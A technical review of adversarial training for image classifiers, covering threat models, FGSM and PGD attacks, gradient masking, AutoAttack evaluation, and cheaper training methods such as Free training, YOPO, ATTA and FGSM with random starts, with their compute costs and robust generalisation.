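# Adversarial training: cutting its computational cost and bounding its robust generalisation

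## Robust risk, attacks and what adversarial training costs

Adversarial training trains machine learning models to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. At each training step, an algorithm searches for changes to the current examples that raise the model's loss, and the model then learns from the changed examples. Most work on the method concerns image classifiers. The method has two persistent drawbacks: it needs several times the computation of ordinary training, and the robustness a model reaches on its training data carries over poorly to new data. Research on attacks that need less computation addresses the first drawback, and a largely separate body of statistical theory addresses the second. It is not obvious how far progress on one affects the other.

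An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. It misclassified 99% after the researchers shifted every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read. Large networks fail under far smaller changes. A shift of 0.007 per pixel made GoogLeNet, an image network, label a picture of a panda "gibbon", although it had classified the original correctly.

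### Threat model and robust risk

A claim of robustness means little without a description of what the attacker may do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore begins with a set of allowed perturbations, now usually called the threat model. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which lets the attacker change every coordinate of the input by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to 8 on its 0–255 scale. An ℓ2 threat model instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Either ball only roughly approximates the changes a person would not notice, and a model that is robust inside the ball may still fail on a rotated or blurred image.

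Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Adversarial training nearly always aims at white-box robustness, because a defence that works only while its details stay secret is fragile.

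Let L(θ, x, y) be the ordinary loss of a model with parameters θ on an input x with label y. The adversarial loss is the largest value that this loss takes anywhere in the threat model:

h(θ, x, y) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The robust risk is the expected adversarial loss on a fresh example from the data distribution D, and the empirical robust risk is the average over the n training examples:

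R(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ h(θ, x, y) ]

Rₙ(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ h(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The robust generalisation gap is R(θ) − Rₙ(θ). Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) use the same definitions in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* and note that these reduce to the definitions for ordinary learning when ε = 0.

Adversarial training tries to find the parameters with the lowest empirical robust risk:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

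Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939. In the formula, the outer minimisation trains the model and the inner maximisation attacks it. If its value is small, no allowed perturbation does much damage to any training example, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Making this value small is a stronger aim than resisting a list of known attacks.

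Adversarial training needs most of its extra computation because the maximum is inside the sum, so every training example has its own perturbation δᵢ. If a single perturbation δ had to serve all inputs, as in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), training could keep it in memory and improve it a little at each step along with the weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that this alternating scheme is unavailable when each example poses a separate problem. Once the weights have changed, the perturbation that was worst for an image in the last round may also no longer be the worst. Finding the exact worst perturbation for a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, so training has to use approximate searches.

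Given a good perturbation, the outer step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed input and updates the weights as usual. This update ignores how the worst perturbation itself moves as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this for smooth losses and exact maximisers, because the gradient at a maximiser then gives a descent direction for the adversarial loss. Neither condition holds for common networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the adversarial loss on training examples fell steadily.

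### One-step and multi-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, replaces the loss around x with a straight-line approximation. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Then L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, and when each coordinate of δ may be at most ε in size, the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient:

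δ = ε · sign(g)

The attack runs the model forward on x to get the loss, then backward to get g. It keeps only the signs of g, adds the resulting perturbation to the image, and clips the pixel values to their valid range.

Projected gradient descent with K steps (PGD-K) takes smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one. It starts from δ = 0 or from a random point in the ball and then repeats the following update K times, where α is the step size:

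δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

The clipping is the projection, which moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its boundary. The attack is called "descent" because it descends on the negative loss, which increases the loss itself. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both in pixel levels. If the perturbation starts at zero, a coordinate whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. If the gradient changes sign, the coordinate reverses direction. FGSM cannot reverse a coordinate because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image.

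PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation either. To see how far short it might fall, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. This is plausible for networks trained against PGD, but the experiment cannot rule out a few isolated perturbations with much higher losses.

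### Why a weak attack misleads

Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The errors an attack finds are real, but it may miss others, so the figure is an upper estimate of true robustness. For one CIFAR-10 model trained with PGD-7, Mądry and colleagues measured 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

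Gradient masking can produce differences much larger than ten points. A model's gradients are masked when adversarial examples exist but the gradients no longer point towards them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a simple cause. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes no decision, but it drives the predicted probability of the chosen class to almost exactly 1. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images, 79.67% under a strong version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and 40.22% once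 they added other attacks.

Gradient masking was common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from ICLR 2018 that were claimed to be secure against white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on masking. Adversarial training can also produce masking if it uses a weak attack, because the model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by making its gradients less useful to that attack.

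Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such errors harder. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
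- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an example as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, and it uses the same settings for every model, so nobody can tune the test in favour of a defence. Using different attacks matters because each one fails in some cases. One model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under AutoAttack. Across 49 deterministic models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

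AutoAttack is still commonly used to measure robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack and lists 98 CIFAR-10 models for ε = 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that plain PGD typically comes within 1% of AutoAttack's result with far less computation. But confirming that PGD was strong enough requires running a stronger attack. Croce and Hein themselves describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a model that passes it may still fall to an attack designed for that model.

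### Counting the cost

The forward-backward pass is the natural unit for measuring the compute used in training. The forward half computes the model's loss on a batch of examples, and the backward half computes gradients of that loss. Ordinary training needs one pass per weight update. FGSM training needs two, one for the gradient with respect to the input and a second, on the perturbed input, for the gradient with respect to the weights. PGD-K training needs K passes for the attack and one for the update, or K + 1 in total, so PGD-7 needs eight and PGD-10 needs eleven.

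Published estimates of the extra computation differ slightly. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) says multi-step training is slower by a factor equal to the number of attack steps, which leaves out the pass for the weight update. For FGSM, it counts both passes, so one epoch (one run through the training data) takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) includes the weight-update pass for multi-step attacks too, giving three times the backward passes of ordinary training for PGD-2 and four for PGD-3.

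The number of passes only approximates training time. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports 13.4 seconds per epoch for 3-step PGD training and a ratio that implies about 110 seconds for 40 steps. A straight line through those two figures gives roughly 5.5 seconds for an ordinary epoch and about 2.6 more for each attack step. An attack step therefore took less time here than a full training pass, probably because it needs no weight gradients or weight update. On that line, PGD-10 would take about six times as long as ordinary training, whereas counting passes gives eleven. Training time still grows linearly with K, and extra hardware cannot run the steps in parallel, because each step needs the perturbation from the one before.

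Wong and colleagues cite 80 hours for the original PGD adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 dataset, where fast ordinary training takes minutes.

### The linear case, where the attack is free

For a linear classifier the inner maximisation has an exact solution that needs no search. The classifier predicts from the sign of w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and the labels are y = +1 or −1. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the usual losses fall as it grows, so the attacker's best move is to make the margin as small as possible. A perturbation δ changes it by y(w·δ), which is a sum of separate terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Each term is smallest at δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), where it equals −ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the terms gives the worst-case margin:

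y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

A linear classifier with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0 gives the input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), labelled +1, a margin of 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. With ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 to 0.65, so the classifier is still correct. With ε = 0.3, the worst input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). Its score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.05 = −0.05, so the prediction flips. The worst-case margin reaches zero at ε = 1/3.5, or about 0.286, and no attack with a smaller ε can flip the prediction.

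The term ε‖w‖₁ also explains why tiny changes to each coordinate can do so much damage, since their effects add up over all the coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so at ε = 8/255 an attacker can shift a linear classifier's score by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to x is a negative multiple of y·w, so FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation. Adversarial training then minimises the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), which takes essentially the same computation as ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In the adversarial version the penalty is inside the loss function, so its effect shrinks for examples that the model already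 classifies with a wide margin. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) extends the closed form to other threat models by deriving the worst perturbation for logistic regression under any norm. For ℓ2 perturbations, the Euclidean length of w, about 2.29 in the example, replaces ‖w‖₁.

According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM remains exact for a neural network only if the input gradient is constant throughout the threat model. When the gradient is nearly constant, one step finds a perturbation almost as damaging as ten steps would, but when it varies widely, the single step can land on a harmless point while damaging ones lie nearby.

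### Where the robust risk of a trained model comes from

Suppose that training returns the parameters θ̂. Write R₀ for the lowest robust risk that any classifier could reach, θ† for the best parameters available to the chosen kind of model, and θₙ for the parameters with the lowest empirical robust risk. On average over training sets, the robust risk of the trained model is then at most R₀ plus three errors:

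- approximation error, R(θ†) − R₀
- optimisation error, Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(θₙ)
- generalisation error, R(θ̂) − Rₙ(θ̂)

*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) treats the approximation error, which arises when the model class does not contain the target function. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case in which small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify unaltered images. Wang and colleagues derive the other two terms, the optimisation error and the generalisation error. They concentrate on the generalisation error, which is the robust generalisation gap, because the optimisation error is small in experiments they cite.

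An imperfect attack enters through the optimisation error. Training never sees Rₙ. It sees the average loss under the attack it uses, A(θ), and since an attack can only fall short of the maximum, A(θ) ≤ Rₙ(θ). The optimisation error is then at most the sum of two parts:

[ Rₙ(θ̂) − A(θ̂) ] + [ A(θ̂) − min over θ of A(θ) ]

The first bracket is the attack's shortfall on the final model, and the second is the familiar error of stopping short of the minimum. An attack that uses less compute may enlarge the first, and the training curve would not show the increase because it plots only A.

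The same shortfall distorts measurements of generalisation. Experimenters cannot compute R or Rₙ for a deep network, so they compare losses under some attack on test data and on training data. The gap they measure equals the true gap plus the attack's shortfall on the training set minus its shortfall on the test set. If the two shortfalls are equal, the measured gap is correct even though both losses are too low. If training has made the attack less effective mainly on the training examples, the measured gap is too large. The decomposition alone therefore cannot settle whether training with low-compute attacks generalises worse, but it does show that any comparison needs the same strong attack on both sets.

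Catastrophic overfitting occurs in single-step training when the attack used for training suddenly fails. Robustness to multi-step attacks collapses, often within one epoch, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. Robust overfitting is a gradual failure of generalisation that also occurs with strong attacks. Robust accuracy falls on test data while it keeps rising on training data.

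Two remedies that add little computation recur in the literature. Weight averaging uses a running average of the model's weights during training as the final model. Early stopping ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. The choice of held-out measure matters. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that their ordinary validation error had levelled off while the error on adversarial validation examples was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop.

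## Cheaper attacks: reused gradients and single steps

PGD-7 training uses seven of its eight forward-backward passes for the attack. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers reduced that share by reusing gradients, keeping perturbations from one epoch to the next, and eventually returning to a single attack step. Their papers report speed-ups of up to several hundred times. Much of this came from shorter training schedules and smaller networks, which also make PGD training faster, so the reported figures overstate how much time the new attacks saved.

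### One backward pass for two gradients

A weight update already needs a backward pass, which works from the loss back through the layers towards the input. Extending this pass by one layer also gives the gradient with respect to the input, with almost no extra computation. PGD training uses separate passes for the weight and input gradients. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, take both from the same pass.

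A shared pass allows only one attack step per weight update, and a strong perturbation usually needs several. Free adversarial training therefore uses each minibatch, the small group of examples behind one weight update, m times in a row. Each replay has three steps:

1. Run the perturbed minibatch x + δ forward and backward, and keep both the weight gradient and the input gradient g.
2. Update the weights.
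3. Update the perturbation: δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g), −ε, ε).

Each minibatch starts from the previous one's final δ. Because each minibatch yields m weight updates, training runs for 1/m as many epochs, which keeps the total number of forward-backward passes the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, for example, 200 epochs become 25.

This attack is cruder than PGD. On the first replay, each image carries a perturbation computed for another image, which is little better than noise. By the last replay, the perturbation has had only m − 1 steps computed for its own image, and the weights have changed after each one. Each step is also as large as the ball's radius, so a coordinate that starts at zero can only be at −ε, 0 or ε, except where pixels are clipped to their valid range.

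Even so, the method worked well on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a large image classifier, with m = 8. They tested it with PGD-20 from ten random starting points per image, counting an image as robust only if all ten runs failed. Free training reached 46.33% robust accuracy in 785 minutes, while PGD-7 training reached 45.53% in 5,418 minutes. Ordinary training took 780 minutes. On unaltered images, the Free model was slightly less accurate than the PGD-7 model, at 85.96% against 87.25%. Five repetitions with m = 8 gave nearly the same results, so they are unlikely to be due to luck.

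Robust accuracy rose with the number of replays, m, from 33.41% at m = 2 to 40.73% at m = 4. Raising m from 8 to 10 brought no further gain and lowered clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, by two points. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, Free training with m = 8 beat PGD-7 on both clean and robust accuracy, with 25.58% robust accuracy under PGD-100 against 22.52%. Later work on algorithmic stability also examines how replay affects the robust generalisation gap.

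ImageNet results were more mixed. For ε = 2/255, Free training with m = 4 reached 43.4% robust accuracy in under 50 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs). Earlier teams had used clusters of 53 and 128 GPUs, although they trained against targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen wrong class. At ε = 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues compared Free training directly with PGD-2 training. Even PGD-2 training gave higher accuracy under PGD-100, at 36.3% against 31.8%, and its clean accuracy was four points higher, but it took 10,435 minutes instead of 3,016. A deeper network trained with the Free method almost closed the robustness gap, but it took 2.4 times as long to train as the shallower one, which reduced the speed advantage over PGD-2 from a factor of about 3.5 to about 1.4.

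On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, increasing the number of replays m from 2 to 8 reduced clean accuracy from 71.2% to 58.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at m = 4.

### Repeating only the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, saved computation in a different part of the attack. Their method, YOPO, starts from the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through its first layer. Write f₀ for that layer and G for all the layers after it, so that the loss is L(G(f₀(x + δ)), y). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to δ is

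J₀ᵀ · p

where J₀ holds the derivatives of the first layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. Nearly all the computation goes into p, because it requires a pass through the rest of the network.

YOPO-m-n computes p with a full pass, then holds it fixed while updating the perturbation δ n times using only the first layer. It does this m times, then updates the weights once, using the sum of the weight gradients from the full passes. YOPO-5-3 therefore updates δ 15 times for about as much computation as PGD-5.

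Holding p fixed is only an approximation, since the true p changes as δ moves. It may also save less computation than the number of updates suggests. A plain convolution is linear, so if the first layer is one, J₀ is constant too. All n updates then point in the same direction and are equivalent to one longer step, clipped to the ball. The extra updates can change direction only if the part of the network treated as the first layer includes a nonlinearity.

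Zhang and colleagues derived the method using optimal control, the mathematics of steering systems over time. They treat the layers as time steps and training as a game between a player who sets the weights and an opponent who sets the perturbation. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical condition for optimal control, then links the best perturbation directly only to the first layer's weights. Their theorem assumes that the layers are twice differentiable, which excludes the widely used ReLU networks. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) later analysed the convergence of a modified version, treating it as two nested gradient methods with inexact gradients.

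On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20 after 476 minutes of training. PGD-10 training reached 47.04% in 2,713 minutes, 5.7 times as long. PGD-5 training needs about as much computation per epoch as YOPO-5-3 but took 1,574 minutes, so reducing the computation per epoch accounts for a factor of only 1.7. The remaining factor of 3.3 must have come mainly from training for fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO needs fewer epochs because it learns from the intermediate perturbations, which PGD training discards. This is plausible, but they did not report PGD training on the same short schedule for this network.

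Zhang and colleagues describe Free training with m replays as essentially YOPO-m-1, except that YOPO updates the weights only after processing all m perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues retrained their model with YOPO's network and batch size, using m = 10, and measured 48.03%, close to YOPO's result.

### A leak through batch normalisation

Reusing gradients can cause problems in networks with batch normalisation. These networks rescale each layer's activations by their mean and variance over the current minibatch, and use stored averages when they classify new images. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) encountered the problem in *Fast AdvProp*, where they used adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary and naturally corrupted images. They did not test the models against attackers.

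Fast AdvProp turns about a fifth of the training images into adversarial examples, using one gradient step from a random starting point. The pass that computes this step also provides a gradient for updating the weights. Attacks normally use batch normalisation's stored averages, but doing so made training unstable in Fast AdvProp. When Mei and colleagues used the minibatch's own statistics instead, the network correctly classified 88.0% of the adversarial training images but only 73.3% of the clean ones, although the adversarial images should have been harder.

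They attribute this to information leaking within the minibatch. With batch statistics, the activations for one image depend on all the others, and the network was training on the adversarial images in the same groups in which the attack had produced them. The perturbations could then carry clues about the labels that were unrelated to the images' content. Shuffling the adversarial images between GPUs before the training pass broke up the groups, after which the training curve returned to normal and validation accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%. With some further adjustments, the finished method reached 76.5% on ImageNet, against 76.2% for ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

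Free training also replays a minibatch in unchanged groups, so the same leak could occur there. This could lower the training loss and so exaggerate the measured robust generalisation gap, but it would not inflate robust accuracy on test images, because a deployed network uses its stored averages.

### Perturbations kept from one epoch to the next

Free training reuses perturbations on images they weren't computed for. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, instead reuse each perturbation on the same image in the next epoch. This helps only if the perturbation still works after an epoch of weight updates, so they tested that first. They took perturbations made against the models from three preceding epochs and compared the errors and losses these caused on the old and new models. The ratios were all above 0.93. Perturbations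 transferred less well from models trained the same way with different random seeds.

If perturbations from earlier epochs remain effective, one attack step per epoch can add up to a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of single steps raised the loss as much as running PGD-12 from scratch. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 40 epochs matched PGD-35.

The method, ATTA, has to keep each stored perturbation aligned with its image, because training usually shifts and flips images at random in each epoch. It reverses the shift or flip before storing the perturbation, and keeps a padded version of each image so that nothing is lost at the edges. Without this alignment, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. Weights also change quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations useless, so ATTA discards them every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and starts again from small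 random ones.

With one attack step per epoch, ATTA reached 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20 in 134 minutes, while PGD-10 training reached 47.07% in 2,027 minutes. Here too, the 15-fold speedup combines two savings. PGD-1 training, which also takes one attack step per update, took 435 minutes in the same comparison, so the shorter attack accounts for a factor of about 4.7. ATTA's 40-epoch schedule probably accounts for most of the remaining factor of 3.2. Storing perturbations made the single step far more effective, since PGD-1 training reached only 22.3%. But ATTA's lead over PGD-10 may also be partly due to its shorter schedule, because long runs are more prone to robust overfitting.

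ATTA saves computation but uses more memory, because it stores a perturbation for every training image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a full set of perturbations takes about 0.6 GB at four bytes per value, and somewhat more with padding. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and their perturbations would take roughly 720 GB at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless trained an ImageNet model with two attack steps per epoch in 97 hours on one GPU, presumably by keeping the perturbations outside its memory. The model's robust accuracy was 43.5% at ε = 2/255, almost the same as the published result for Free training.

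### FGSM with a random start

By 2019, most researchers had given up on FGSM training because the resulting models failed against PGD. Free training also takes full-sized sign steps, however, and its models were robust. Wong and colleagues looked for the difference and settled on the starting point: plain FGSM starts from zero, whereas Free training starts from the perturbation left over from the last minibatch. A perturbation made for other images is unlikely to be a particularly good place to start. They therefore suspected that any nonzero start would do, and tried a random one:

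δ₀ ~ Uniform(−ε, ε), drawn separately for each coordinate

δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε )

The weights then learn from x + δ. This takes two forward-backward passes, as plain FGSM training does, and needs no replay or storage.

The step size α determines how close the result comes to the edge of the ball. Suppose the gradient is positive in some coordinate. With α = ε, that coordinate ends up between 0 and ε, reaching ε in half of cases and averaging 0.75ε. With α = 1.25ε, it reaches ε in 62.5% of cases, and the average rises to about 0.86ε. With α = 2ε, it reaches ε wherever it started.

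Wong and colleagues compared these choices on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They used an 18-layer residual network, smaller than the one Shafahi and colleagues used, and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. They averaged the figures for their own runs over three random seeds. "Fast schedule" refers to techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in training networks quickly.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
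|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM, start from previous minibatch | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| The same, with early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
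| Free, m = 8, as published | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 8, fast schedule | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7, as published | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,965.71 |
| PGD-7, fast schedule | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A nonzero start made a useless defence fairly good, and lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 added another two points. In further runs, steps longer than 11/255 reduced robust accuracy to zero. Both 0% results are cases of catastrophic overfitting, and the next section covers its causes. The early-stopping rule ran a 5-step PGD attack on one training minibatch after each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. This preserved some robustness but left clean accuracy near 71%, because training ended before the learning rate had fallen.

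Tramèr and colleagues had already proposed a random start for FGSM in 2017, moving every coordinate by ±ε/2 at random and then taking a gradient step of ε/2. Wong and colleagues tested changes to this method on MNIST with ten random seeds. The original method had an average robust accuracy of 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed completely. Drawing the start from the whole ball raised the average to 72.92%. Using a full-sized step as well raised it to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation to 0.75 points.

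One explanation from Wong and colleagues is that training examples must cover the whole ball. The older random start leaves every coordinate at −ε, 0 or ε, and a network might learn to resist only those values. Their own table makes this doubtful, because a run that started from the previous minibatch's perturbation with a step of ε still reached 42.37%, although its coordinates were confined to the same three values, apart from clipping at the pixel limits.

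Models trained with such a weak attack may only mask their gradients, but exact methods can rule this out for very small networks. Wong and colleagues trained two-layer convolutional networks on MNIST and used integer programming to check every perturbation up to ε = 0.1. They verified 96.8% accuracy for the FGSM-trained model and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The check is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence for their robustness comes only from attacks.

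### How much the single step saves

The published results for Free training and PGD-7 in the table are not directly comparable with the other rows because they come from a different network architecture and weaker test attacks. Both attacks used 20 steps, with ten restarts for Free training and none for PGD-7. The times are not perfectly comparable either, since the public code for Free training took 674 minutes instead of 785 when Wong and colleagues ran it on their own machine.

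The runs on the fast schedule allow a better comparison, because they share a network, a type of GPU and a test. PGD-7 took 68.8 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy. FGSM with a random start and a step of 10/255 took 12.17 minutes and reached 46.06%. FGSM was 5.7 times faster, but its robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower. PGD trained for 40 epochs and FGSM for 30, which accounts for a factor of 1.3 of the speedup. Per epoch, FGSM was about 4.2 times faster, close to the factor of four expected from using two passes instead of eight.

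Wong and colleagues conclude that their method is as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy matches the older published PGD result of 45.80% but is clearly below that of their own PGD-7 run. The fast schedule also shortened PGD training and raised its robust accuracy.

Their best-known figure, a robust CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, is the time needed to reach 45% robust accuracy:

| Training method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
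|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 |
| PGD-7, fast schedule | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8, fast schedule | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| FGSM with random start, fast schedule | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

The six-minute run was about 780 times faster than the original code. Even before the attack changed, training with PGD-7 became 284 times faster with the same number of attack steps. Each epoch took about one-fourteenth of the time because of the smaller network and mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. A cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily to a peak and then falls back to zero, also cut the number of epochs to about one-twentieth. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM made training another 2.8 times faster. The speedup per epoch was larger, but FGSM needed 15 epochs to reach 45%, while PGD-7 needed ten.

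Free training lost its advantage over PGD-7 in this test. Its epochs required the least computation, but it needed 80 of them. With replay, the network returns to each image on fewer separate occasions, and Wong and colleagues found that free training gained less from the cyclic schedule.

On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM training took 12 hours and reached 43.43% robust accuracy, compared with 52 hours and 43.28% for Free training. The FGSM runs used mixed precision and began with smaller images. Mixed precision alone would have cut Free training to about 39 hours. At ε = 4/255, Free training was slightly more robust, with 31.08% against 30.18%, and its clean accuracy was five points higher. When Wong and colleagues ran Free training with the full fast schedule and as much computation as FGSM, without further tuning, it reached at most 27.81%.

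### Better starting points

The random start worked for 30 epochs but failed in longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs. With a random start, robustness collapsed after about 70 epochs. The best checkpoint had 37.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the final model had 0%. PGD-2 training did not collapse. PGD-2 is in effect FGSM started from a point that is already adversarial, so Jia and colleagues looked for such points in perturbations that training had already produced.

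They tried three sources for the starting perturbation, under the collective name FGSM-PGI:

- FGSM-BP uses the perturbation from the previous minibatch, which belongs to other images.
- FGSM-EP uses the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch, much as ATTA does.
- FGSM-MEP keeps a decaying sum of the signed gradients for each image over all earlier epochs, and uses it to update the starting perturbation.

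They also added a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss. If δ₀ is the starting perturbation, δ the perturbation after the gradient step, and f the network's output, the weights minimise

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²

with λ = 10. The added term penalises the network if its output changes much between the two points, which encourages it to vary smoothly around each image.

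FGSM-MEP with the regulariser reached 49.00% under AutoAttack in 73 minutes, and its final model was also its best. PGD training took 265 minutes and reached 48.68% at its best checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy. Without the regulariser, FGSM-MEP took 51 minutes and reached 43.99%. A plain random start with the regulariser did not collapse and reached 46.80%, so the stored gradients added only 2.2 points once the regulariser was in place. The starting point required no extra gradient computation, but the regulariser lengthened training by more than 40%.

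It is also unclear how much storing a separate perturbation for each image helps. Without the regulariser, starting from perturbations left over from other images gave 43.30%, and starting from each image's own perturbation from the previous epoch gave 43.39%. This fits the suspicion of Wong and colleagues that the exact starting point hardly matters. FGSM-EP needs as much storage as ATTA, and FGSM-MEP needs about twice as much because it keeps both a perturbation and a gradient sum for every image. Jia and colleagues say they used only FGSM-BP on ImageNet because of these storage needs. At ε = 8/255 on ImageNet, it reached 14.33% under PGD-50, while FGSM with a random start fell to 0%.

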